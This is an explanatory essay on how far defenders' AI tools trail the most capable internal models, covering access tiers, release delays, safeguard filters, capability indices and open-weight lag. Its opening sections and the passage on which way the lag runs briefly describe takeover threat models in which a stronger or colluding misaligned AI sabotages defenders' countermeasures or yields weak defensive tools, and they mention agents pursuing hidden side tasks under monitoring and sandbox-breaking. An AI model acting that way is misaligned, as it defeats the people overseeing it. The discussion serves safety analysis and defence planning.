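# Why defenders' AI tools lag behind the most capable frontier system

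## Which AI systems defenders use, and what it means for them to lag

The frontier system is the most capable AI model in existence at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Developers usually keep such a model inside the company at first. Defenders are the people who have to test the model, contain it, or withstand attacks that others make with it: evaluators, regulators, the developer's own safety staff, security teams, and the general public. Defenders also use AI, but their tools often lag, meaning that the AI they can get is older or weaker than the frontier system, or refuses some of the work they need done.

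Defenders' lag matters because how dangerous an AI system is depends partly on the defenses it faces. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) says an AI has a "decisive strategic advantage" if it would succeed in an attempt to take over the world. Whether a model has this advantage depends on the world's defenses as well as the model. A model that could overrun today's computer networks might fail against networks that an equally capable model had already searched for flaws and repaired. So besides trying to give AIs good motives, people can try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over, and Carlsmith thinks they should.

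Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the same point in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in one branch of which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers within a few years while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. An attacker will find lots of software flaws if only the attacker has a superhuman bug finder, but if developers have one too, they can run it on their code before every release until there's little left to find. Similarly, a person facing a superhuman manipulator could have an only slightly weaker AI analyse the manipulator's messages for them.

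Buterin's argument depends heavily on defenders' AI being "only slightly weaker", and he more or less grants this, since he thinks defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a rival AI with good motives could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully. But he feared that defenders six months behind would lose anyway, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would have felt better with several companies within three months of the frontier. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI progress could accelerate, replied in the same thread that six months seemed fine, because a takeover and the physical infrastructure to resist one would both take years to roll out. Much of this depends on how much AI improves in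 six months, since that lag is a modest handicap when progress is slow but could be hopeless when it is explosive.

Two other worries don't depend on the length of the delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, asked in the thread why, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead, nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis. A capable model protects people only once someone turns it into a tool and gets it to those who need it. Carlsmith points out that if the only way to hold one powerful AI in check is to surround it with others, they might all be able to take over together if they could coordinate. On this view, giving defenders stronger AI also adds risk, and he sees some value in defences that rely less on powerful AI, such as tools whose workings humans can verify.

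### What defenders use AI for

Overseers (the evaluators, regulators and company safety staff) use AI to test and monitor other AI systems. The models they watch can produce far more activity than people have time to read, so a second model reads it for them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, describes an experiment of this kind in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR had one model review the actions of an AI agent working on a task from HCAST, METR's task collection, and flag cases where the agent was pursuing a different task on the side. The reviewer's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent, so an overseer using last year's model is at a disadvantage when monitoring a newer one.

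Overseers also depend on what a company lets them see and share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Security teams use AI to sort alerts, respond to break-ins, and find and fix software flaws before someone else exploits them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Security product scans code. The customer picks a repository, and the model reads through it and lists the flaws it finds. Each flaw comes with a category, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested patch that a human must approve.

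Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has spent 2026 running successive Claude models over its code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, quotes Mozilla's Brian Grinstead, who found that each round left fewer and subtler bugs, but that the newest model still roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, so its enthusiasm may be slightly inflated. Still, the bugs left in a well-scanned program are the ones older models missed, which gives a security team good reason to want the newest model.

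For the general public, defence mostly means everyday judgements about whether a message is a scam, a link is safe or a rumour is true. Buterin mentions Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that does its scanning on the user's own phone, and he would like everyone to have AI that runs locally and is loyal to them. Failing that, he thinks it would help a good deal if politicians, civil servants and other direct decision-makers had such tools.

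Many organisations fall somewhere between security teams and the public. *The dual-use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, names small organisations, open-source maintainers and local governments, which may lack both the tools that others have and the expertise and staff to respond. A town council with no security staff is in much the same position as a private citizen, however good the best defensive AI becomes.

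### Four levels of access

What a defender can use depends first on whom the developer lets in.

- An internal model is one that a company's own staff use and outsiders cannot. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described one under the name "Model 2", as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, relates. It was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic then offered to anyone outside, and Anthropic meant to keep it for internal use.
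- A restricted model is open to vetted organisations outside the company. Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, is the current example from Anthropic.
- A public model is one that anyone may use through the developer's service, with the developer's safeguards in place. Safeguards are trained refusals, plus separate filters that block requests judged dangerous. Claude Fable 5.2 is a public model.
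- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, like the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Users can retrain such a model to drop its refusals, and the developer can't take it back.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on the governance of internal models, predicted that AI companies would first use their most advanced systems internally. Models therefore tend to start at the top of this list and move down later, if at all.

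Output-only access is a halfway arrangement in which a defender receives a model's results, such as a patch, but can't prompt the model. Anthropic argues that this is much safer because the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model directly. Business customers can get scans by Mythos 5.2 this way without passing the vetting for Mythos itself.

Mythos and Fable are the same model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms from the technical documentation that they differ only in their safeguards. Filters check each request to Fable for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content. If they flag a request, a less capable model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The substitute is deliberately weaker. When the first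 Fable came out in June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

The filters also block ordinary defensive work, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defences) and writing exploits, which a security team may need to do to prove that a flaw is real. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's verification programmes.

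### Three ways to lag

Defenders can lag behind the frontier in three ways. Calendar lag is the time between a model's first use inside a company and the day a given defender can use that model or an equally capable one. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the frontier system and the defender's model on the same day. A lag in permitted use occurs when a defender has a strong model that refuses the task.

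A model's ability and its refusals can limit a user separately. On a test of agents doing scientific research, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos, so a Fable user loses almost nothing on that kind of work. But if the same user asks for a working exploit, they get Opus 4.8 instead. Someone running an open-weight model can remove the refusals but is still limited by the model's ability.

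Here is what a capability gap looks like on a single task. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public, to see how many they would rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, Pogorelec reports. That works out at about 190 misses for Mythos and 340 for Opus. (Anthropic ran the test itself, and the models may have met some of these flaws in training, so the figures say less about flaws that nobody has found yet.)

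Permitted use can change without anyone training a stronger model. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. In early testing of Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Pogorelec. Together, the two cybersecurity cuts would leave about a sixth of the original interruptions, though this estimate is rough because the counts may not match. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before, so most of the interruptions removed were presumably false alarms. Penetration testing and exploit writing are still blocked.

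The same calendar lag produces a larger capability gap when models improve faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best models' scores began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. A defender who stayed exactly six months behind would have seen the capability gap nearly double.

### What a capability index measures

That estimate rests on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress. Any single benchmark is useful for only a while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all end up near 100%. The index gets round this by estimating a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope s for each benchmark, so that they fit all the known scores as well as possible:

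expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because many models share some benchmarks, the fit can also compare two models that have none in common.

The index's scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and those models came out about fourteen months apart. METR's time horizon also helps interpret a gap in scores. It is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of that horizon. By this rule, a model 10 points behind the leader handles tasks a quarter as long, such as one-hour tasks when the leader handles four-hour ones. The rule may no longer hold for the newest models.

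A general index can also mislead defenders. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may score low overall and still be very good in its own field, and it keeps a separate cybersecurity index with its own benchmarks. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for benchmarks. If so, those models are further behind than their scores suggest.

Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's analysis, explains that it uses Epoch's method with the company's internal benchmarks added, and that Anthropic first included it in the documentation for Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos. You can't set an AECI score beside a public ECI score. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly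 internal benchmarks, and few results connect these to the public data. (The first published version also pinned the 130 to the wrong model, because Anthropic had released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fixed this in the next one.)

Model 2 was 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz interprets as about a month of progress. He suspects that estimate is too low, because the model did much better on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. If an internal model is built for research, a general index may be a poor measure of its lead in that area.

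### Which way the lag runs

The comparisons so far have been with the frontier system, but defenders may face a different one. If the adversary is a misbehaving internal model, outside overseers necessarily lag because they can't use it. The company's safety staff can, and may have one copy monitor another. The monitor is then as new and as capable as the model it watches, but it may share that model's faults. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised a broader form of this worry in reply to Buterin's essay. He argued that if all the best AIs are misaligned and on the same side, they could fail to produce the defensive technology that would stop them, or produce poor versions of it.

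The lag can favour the defender when the attacker is a criminal with an open-weight model. Project Glasswing was based on this idea. Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws before malicious actors got similar models. A small firm with only Fable probably also has a much stronger model than the criminal, which may be all it needs to check and patch its own code. But the firm can't get Fable to write an exploit to test its repairs, while the criminal can strip the refusals out of an open-weight model and ask it for one.

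States' access to AI is the hardest to judge. A state might train its own models, steal someone else's, or get access through a company on its territory. Axios reported that Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. A security team facing a foreign intelligence service usually can't know which of these routes the service has used, so it can't tell whether its own AI tools are ahead or behind.

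## Why a lag arises and when acceleration widens it

A new AI model usually spends months inside the company that trained it before anyone outside can use it. Companies spend this time testing the model for safety, measuring its capabilities and refining it, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025). OpenAI spent six months on this kind of work with GPT-4, as *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) notes. Even a company eager to release its model would need some of that time, but any further delay is the company's choice.

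### Getting a model ready for outsiders

Safety testing of Mythos Preview led to a longer wait. Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the group behind *AI 2027*. Because the tests showed a large jump in ability, Anthropic gave the model to Project Glasswing's partners instead of releasing it generally. The first public model of the same class, Fable 5, came out on 9 June, 15 weeks after internal use began. Axios noted that this was quick for a company that had initially believed no existing safeguards were good enough.

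Safeguards seem to explain much of the wait. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed the Fable models to release abilities like those of Mythos Preview more widely. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Fortune (2026) that Fable 5 came out when it did largely because the company had grown more confident in its guardrails. Testers had tried extensively to get past the filters before the release.

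This step may take longer for stronger models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, but OpenAI confirmed on the record that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

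A company still has to turn a safe model into a product. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel lists the steps in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). The company has to build an interface, set up secure hosting with its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model on tasks customers want but its own researchers don't need, such as making slides or animated videos.

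### Reasons to hold a model back

AI companies have limited computing power, and chips that are serving customers can't run the companies' own experiments at the same time. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and ten of them brought up this trade-off. One, who used to work at a leading AI company, guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. The supply of computing power is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year. This growth helps outsiders only if the companies' own demand grows more slowly.

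Scarce computing also makes a released model expensive. When Fable 5 came out, the developer Simon Willison used $110 worth of it in one day, Tech Brew reported. His subscription covered it, but Anthropic planned to charge subscribers for usage after the first two weeks. A town council that can't afford the newest model also lags, even though the model is public.

Companies also worry about whom their models might help. According to Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record in October by saying that it had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms controlled from China. In 12 of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held with researchers, the risk of helping rivals came up as a reason to expect companies to keep research-capable models internal, making it the most common reason. A rival could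 use such a model for its own research, or train a cheaper model on its answers, which is called distillation. One PhD student expected companies to keep their largest models to themselves and sell only smaller ones distilled from them, which would leave defenders behind even on release day.

Sometimes a government imposes the delay. In June a US export order shut off newer versions of Mythos, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept theirs. Laws can have a milder effect. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model to the public, as *Beware delaying public deployment* notes. Rules that apply only at release make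 it relatively easier to keep a model inside the company.

The last cause is the value of using a model first. Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would give competitors the same tools that could speed up its own research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes a similar point about any scarce expertise that a company can automate, and quotes Amodei's remark that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Both this motive and the fear of helping rivals get stronger as models get better at research.

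### Patel's prediction that the gap will widen

Patel concludes that the gap between internal and public models will grow by default. He thinks that as AI speeds up AI research, companies will give up more progress with each release, because a launch takes staff and computing away from building the next model. Releases may also become unpopular. If each new model clearly puts another group of workers out of a job, companies might fear a harsh government response, which they could avoid by using the model quietly themselves.

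Meanwhile the benefit of release falls, because a company can expect to earn much more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a bit more of today's AI. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) approvingly quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked investor letter. The letter estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and that over 70% of the company's computing goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These figures make Anthropic look like a research project that sells some of its output on the side. But they are an investor's estimates, and even on these figures outsiders account for most Claude use.

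So far, competition has kept companies releasing new models. In Epoch AI's records, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together released six models between 18 November 2025 and 9 June 2026 that each set a new high on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about one every six weeks. If a company had withheld its best model for a year, the models it sold would have fallen far behind its competitors'.

But competition only forces a company to match its rivals' public models. A leader whose internal model is ten points ahead of its rivals can release one that is a single point better than theirs and keep its customers. So competition limits the gap between internal and public models only while the race is close, and Patel has in mind the case where one company pulls away. A close race also gives each company more reason to keep research tools from the others.

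The need for revenue is a stronger objection, at least for now. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that people overrate the chance of secrecy, because the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing sales. Anthropic's growth had slowed by October, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open-weight models limit what everyone else can charge. A company in that position needs to sell something the free models can't match. But the limit on prices also gives Patel some support, because thin margins make each sale less attractive compared with research.

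Another interviewed researcher, who works at a leading AI company, saw "vast incentives" for AI companies to trade with the outside world, since they know so little about every field except AI. This seems especially true of defence, because Anthropic doesn't know a power company's control software or a hospital's network and can hardly protect them without help from people who do.

The interviewees leaned toward Patel's view. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. But Field and colleagues interviewed only 25 of the 182 people they invited, and the sample wasn't random, so the interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than as a poll.

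Patel's own essay gives another reason to doubt his prediction. He argues that the problems a company must solve to release a model safely are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model to build its successor. If so, a careful company will have to do most of the safety work anyway, and release requires less extra work than he suggests, though his prediction still fits a company that skips the safety work.

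Whether the calendar lag will lengthen, as Patel predicts, depends on incentives that could lengthen or shorten it. Patel also argues that the same delay means a bigger capability gap when progress is faster, and that argument doesn't depend on assumptions about motives.

### The arithmetic of a delay

Suppose the frontier system's capability at time t is C(t), and defenders get each model after a delay L. Their model today is as good as the frontier system was L ago, so

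gap = C(t) − C(t − L)

The gap is simply the progress made during the last L. If progress is steady at a rate r, this becomes

gap = r × L

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. With a delay of 90 days, the gap is 14 × 90/365, or about 3.5 points. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, the frontier would gain 26.6 points a year and the same delay would produce a gap of about 6.6 points. The delay would have to fall to about 47 days to keep the gap at 3.5 points.

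These numbers are only illustrative, because the 14 points describe the best public models from all companies, while METR's 1.9 describes one company on its own version of the index, and the two scales can't be converted. Under the old rule of thumb, a 5-point gain doubles the length of task a model can handle. If that still held, the frontier system would go from handling tasks 1.6 times as long as the defender's model can handle to tasks 2.5 times as long.

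A single speed-up widens the gap for only 90 days. On the day it happens, defenders are still 3.5 points behind. After 45 days, progress has been fast for half of the last 90 days, and the gap is about 5 points. After 90 days, progress has been fast for the whole period, and the gap levels off at 6.6 points because the models that defenders receive are now improving at the faster rate too. The gap keeps growing only if progress continues to accelerate, the delay lengthens, or defenders depend on a developer that hasn't sped up. The table shows each of these cases over two years, starting from a gap of 3.5 points.

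| What happens | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stays at 14 points a year, delay stays at 90 days | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Progress jumps to 1.9 times the rate, delay stays at 90 days | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Progress jumps, and the delay falls to 47 days | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Progress jumps, and the delay grows to 180 days within the first year | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| The rate of progress doubles every year, delay stays at 90 days | 6.3 | 12.7 |
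| Progress jumps at the leader, but defenders use a developer still gaining 14 points a year | 16.1 | 28.7 |

The last row is by far the worst for defenders. The leader gains 26.6 points a year and the defenders' supplier gains 14, so the gap grows by 12.6 points a year, on top of the 3.5 points caused by the release delay. If the slower developer released every model on the day it finished training, defenders would recover only those 3.5 points. How much acceleration widens the lag therefore depends heavily on whether it happens across the industry or at one company, and on whether defenders can get that company's models.

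### How capabilities spread

Before anyone had measured such a speed-up, researchers had worked out why leaders tend to stay ahead while everyone else also gets better models. The fullest account is by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, an actor invests i dollars in training. Hardware turns the dollars into computing operations, which they write as f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into performance p:

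p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both hardware and algorithms improve over time, so the same money buys more performance each year. This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model, and that includes the biggest spenders. (*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had described the same two effects for training data.)

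The largest AI company is the first to reach a dangerous ability, such as finding serious flaws in an operating system. Later, better chips and algorithms bring that ability within reach of a mid-sized company, and eventually of an individual. By then the largest company has moved on to something stronger, so it keeps its advantage even as the ability spreads.

Pilz and colleagues then relax some of the model's assumptions, and most of the changes favour the leader. The largest companies have raised their spending faster than others. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. These companies also keep their best algorithms secret, so the improvements no longer reach everyone. Pilz and colleagues add in a footnote that AI good enough at research could make the leader's training even more efficient. This research acceleration would put the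 rest of the world in the last row of the table.

A performance ceiling helps those who are behind. A classifier that reads handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy can hardly get better, so smaller players catch up. Some defensive work may have such a ceiling. A program contains a finite number of flaws, and once a somewhat older model has found nearly all the important ones, a better model adds little. Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests that large programs are not yet close to this ceiling, since each new Claude model has kept finding more flaws.

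In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time it takes for an ability to spread an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. She doesn't think governments can keep a given level of AI ability out of terrorists' hands for long, because it's often only a couple of years before a system that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a gaming laptop. She compares this to a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

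Toner would rather use the buffer to make society harder to hurt. Some of this work uses frontier AI, such as building new abilities into security software before attackers have them, but much of it doesn't, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a major cyberattack. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already urged this kind of preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), as a complement to controls on which AI systems people develop and how they spread. Toner thinks companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new abilities for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting dangerous abilities, so that preparation starts sooner.

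Acceleration affects the buffer differently from the gap. If open-weight models are G points behind when the frontier system first gains a dangerous ability, and they improve at a rate f, the buffer lasts G/f. With a gap of 7 points, again only as an illustration, open-weight models improving at 14 points a year reach the ability six months later. If they and the frontier system both speed up 1.9-fold and the gap stays at 7 points, they reach it in a little over three months. If only the frontier system speeds up, it gains each new ability earlier while the open-weight models reach it when they would have anyway, so the buffer gets longer.

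Society therefore gets the most warning about criminals when outside overseers are furthest behind. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people, and says she is much less optimistic about adapting to AI systems that might themselves get out of control. She also warns that if progress is very fast, the buffer might be too short for any of this to work.

### Whether acceleration also helps defenders

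An accelerating developer can use its best model for defence before releasing it publicly. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, and now does it with Claude Security's scans, which give users only the model's output. Pilz and colleagues expected large developers to be able to defend others in this way. They add that a developer can run many more copies of its model than an attacker can, which might help even when the models are equally good.

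The same arithmetic favors defenders who have early access. If they use the frontier system while attackers have only the public model from 90 days ago, the speed-up raises the defenders' lead from 3.5 points to 6.6. For this reason, *Beware delaying public deployment* considers deliberately keeping the gap large, and says this may be the best strategy against catastrophic misuse in the near term. The essay opposes delay overall, partly because it leaves fewer defenders with good tools, and partly because society would be badly prepared if the public models later jumped forward.

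Faster research should improve defensive tools too. A model that writes better code can write better patches, and whatever speeds up training an attacker's model can speed up training a monitor. If everything a defender does sped up by the same factor as the frontier, the delay would shrink from 90 days to 47 and the gap wouldn't widen.

Much of a defender's work isn't AI work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview found "thousands" of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software in its first month of tests, and that 99% of them were still unfixed when Anthropic announced the model. A month is little time to fix anything, and Anthropic hadn't yet reported how many of the findings were confirmed. Still, the figure shows how far finding flaws can outpace fixing them. Someone has to check that each flaw is real, write a repair that doesn't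 break anything else, and persuade everyone who runs the program to install it. Before any of this, an organisation may need months to approve the purchase of an AI tool.

Suppose a defender's 90-day delay consists of 30 days of work that AI can speed up and 60 days of review, purchasing and installation. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) If the work AI can speed up becomes 1.9 times as fast, it takes 16 days, and the total delay falls only to 76 days. With the frontier advancing 26.6 points a year, the gap is then 5.5 points. Even if that work took no time, the remaining 60 days would leave a gap of 4.4 points, more than the 3.5 points before anything sped up.

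Organisations can shorten those 60 days too, but they have less reason to hurry than an AI company. A professor told Field and colleagues that once AI can do whole research projects, people will become the bottleneck and companies will try to remove them "by all means". A hospital can't remove people from its patching process as readily, because a bad patch could shut down the systems its patients depend on.

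## How far released and open-weight models trail internal ones

From late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored an average of about 5 AECI points higher than its best public one. Jacob Brinton calculated this figure in a LessWrong essay, *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, using a chart of the models' scores by date in METR's assessment of the company.

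METR dated each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. If a smaller group had some of the models earlier, the company's lead was slightly larger than estimated. The 5-point estimate is too high for the organisations in Project Glasswing, because they could use Mythos Preview weeks before the public got anything like it.

Changing the assumptions has little effect on the result. The average rises to 5.4 if you account for the period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 and the public was back to using an older model. Another of Brinton's variants gives 4.5.

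How much time 5 points represents depends on how fast scores are rising. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways, using a trend of 29 points a year. At that pace, 5 points is about two months of progress. Before October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose only about half as fast, so 5 points would have been nearly four months.

dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates on the chart as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That is about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. (Mowshowitz's estimate of a month for Model 2 assumes a slower trend.)

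Most of the average gap seems to come from Mythos Preview. For 15 weeks, about half of Brinton's period, Anthropic's staff had this model and the public had nothing in its class. If the gap was 1.7 points throughout the second half, it must have averaged about 8.3 points during those 15 weeks to give an overall average of 5. This is a rough check, since the gap was probably larger than 1.7 points at times in the second half. But it suggests that public users were far behind in the spring and much closer for at least some of the time afterwards.

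### How long companies keep new models to themselves

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The wait for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have been between two and nine months. Amodei said in early 2025 that Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months before, but the company had released two models under that name, in June and October 2024. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it almost four months later, in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's records.

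People were already debating in early 2025 whether companies were keeping models internal for longer before release. Some thought they weren't, or that the delays were getting shorter, and in calendar time that view has held up fairly well. Anthropic's 15 weeks with Mythos Preview is about half of GPT-4's seven months, although the GPT-4 figure counts from the end of pretraining and the Mythos figure from the first use by staff.

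The average delay before release counts only models that were released. Model 2, which Anthropic meant to keep for internal use, has no release date, so the average excludes it. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. If the companies never release those models, the average will exclude them too and look as reassuring as it does now.

Because progress has sped up, the same release delay now leaves outsiders further behind. Before April 2024, the frontier gained about 4 points every seven months, the length of the delay before GPT-4's release. At the current pace of 14 points a year, it gains that much in 15 weeks.

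### How far open-weight models trail public ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a closed model first reaching a score and each major open-weight model matching it, using the date the open model's weights became public. Closed models are those whose weights the developer keeps private, and Raschka included only those the public could use. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was 130 days behind.

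The current leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. No open-weight model had beaten it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind then. A government office that refuses to run Chinese models on its own machines therefore faces roughly twice the lag.

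As Raschka says, the companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was the first public model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Adding Anthropic's average internal lead of two months would put Kimi about five months behind what Anthropic's staff could use. This estimate is very rough because it applies a February-to-September average to a model from November.

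A short lag in time can also coincide with a large gap in capability if the leading models have just jumped ahead. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026, a week after Fable 5. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But it scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index, while Fable 5 scored 60.

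Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that the gap had narrowed to 5 points by 1 September. Mozilla describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle, so a single day's figure partly reflects who released a model last.

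Mozilla also converted the lag into a difference in the length of task models can handle. Its fit to METR's data puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed models, and the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). This difference may not matter to a defender whose tasks are all short.

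### Why government tests find a longer lag

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers find it harder to tune their models for private benchmarks.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which uses some private tests, found that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model on par overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on CAISI's private software test it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6.

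Here are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported software problems (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench: building attacks from known browser flaws (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
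| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles (public) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on the private one. The gap may be smaller on the public test because GLM-5.2 was trained on it, or because it is easier and models score similarly on easy tests. GLM-5.2 is also far behind on the two exploit and puzzle tests, even though they are public.

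### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

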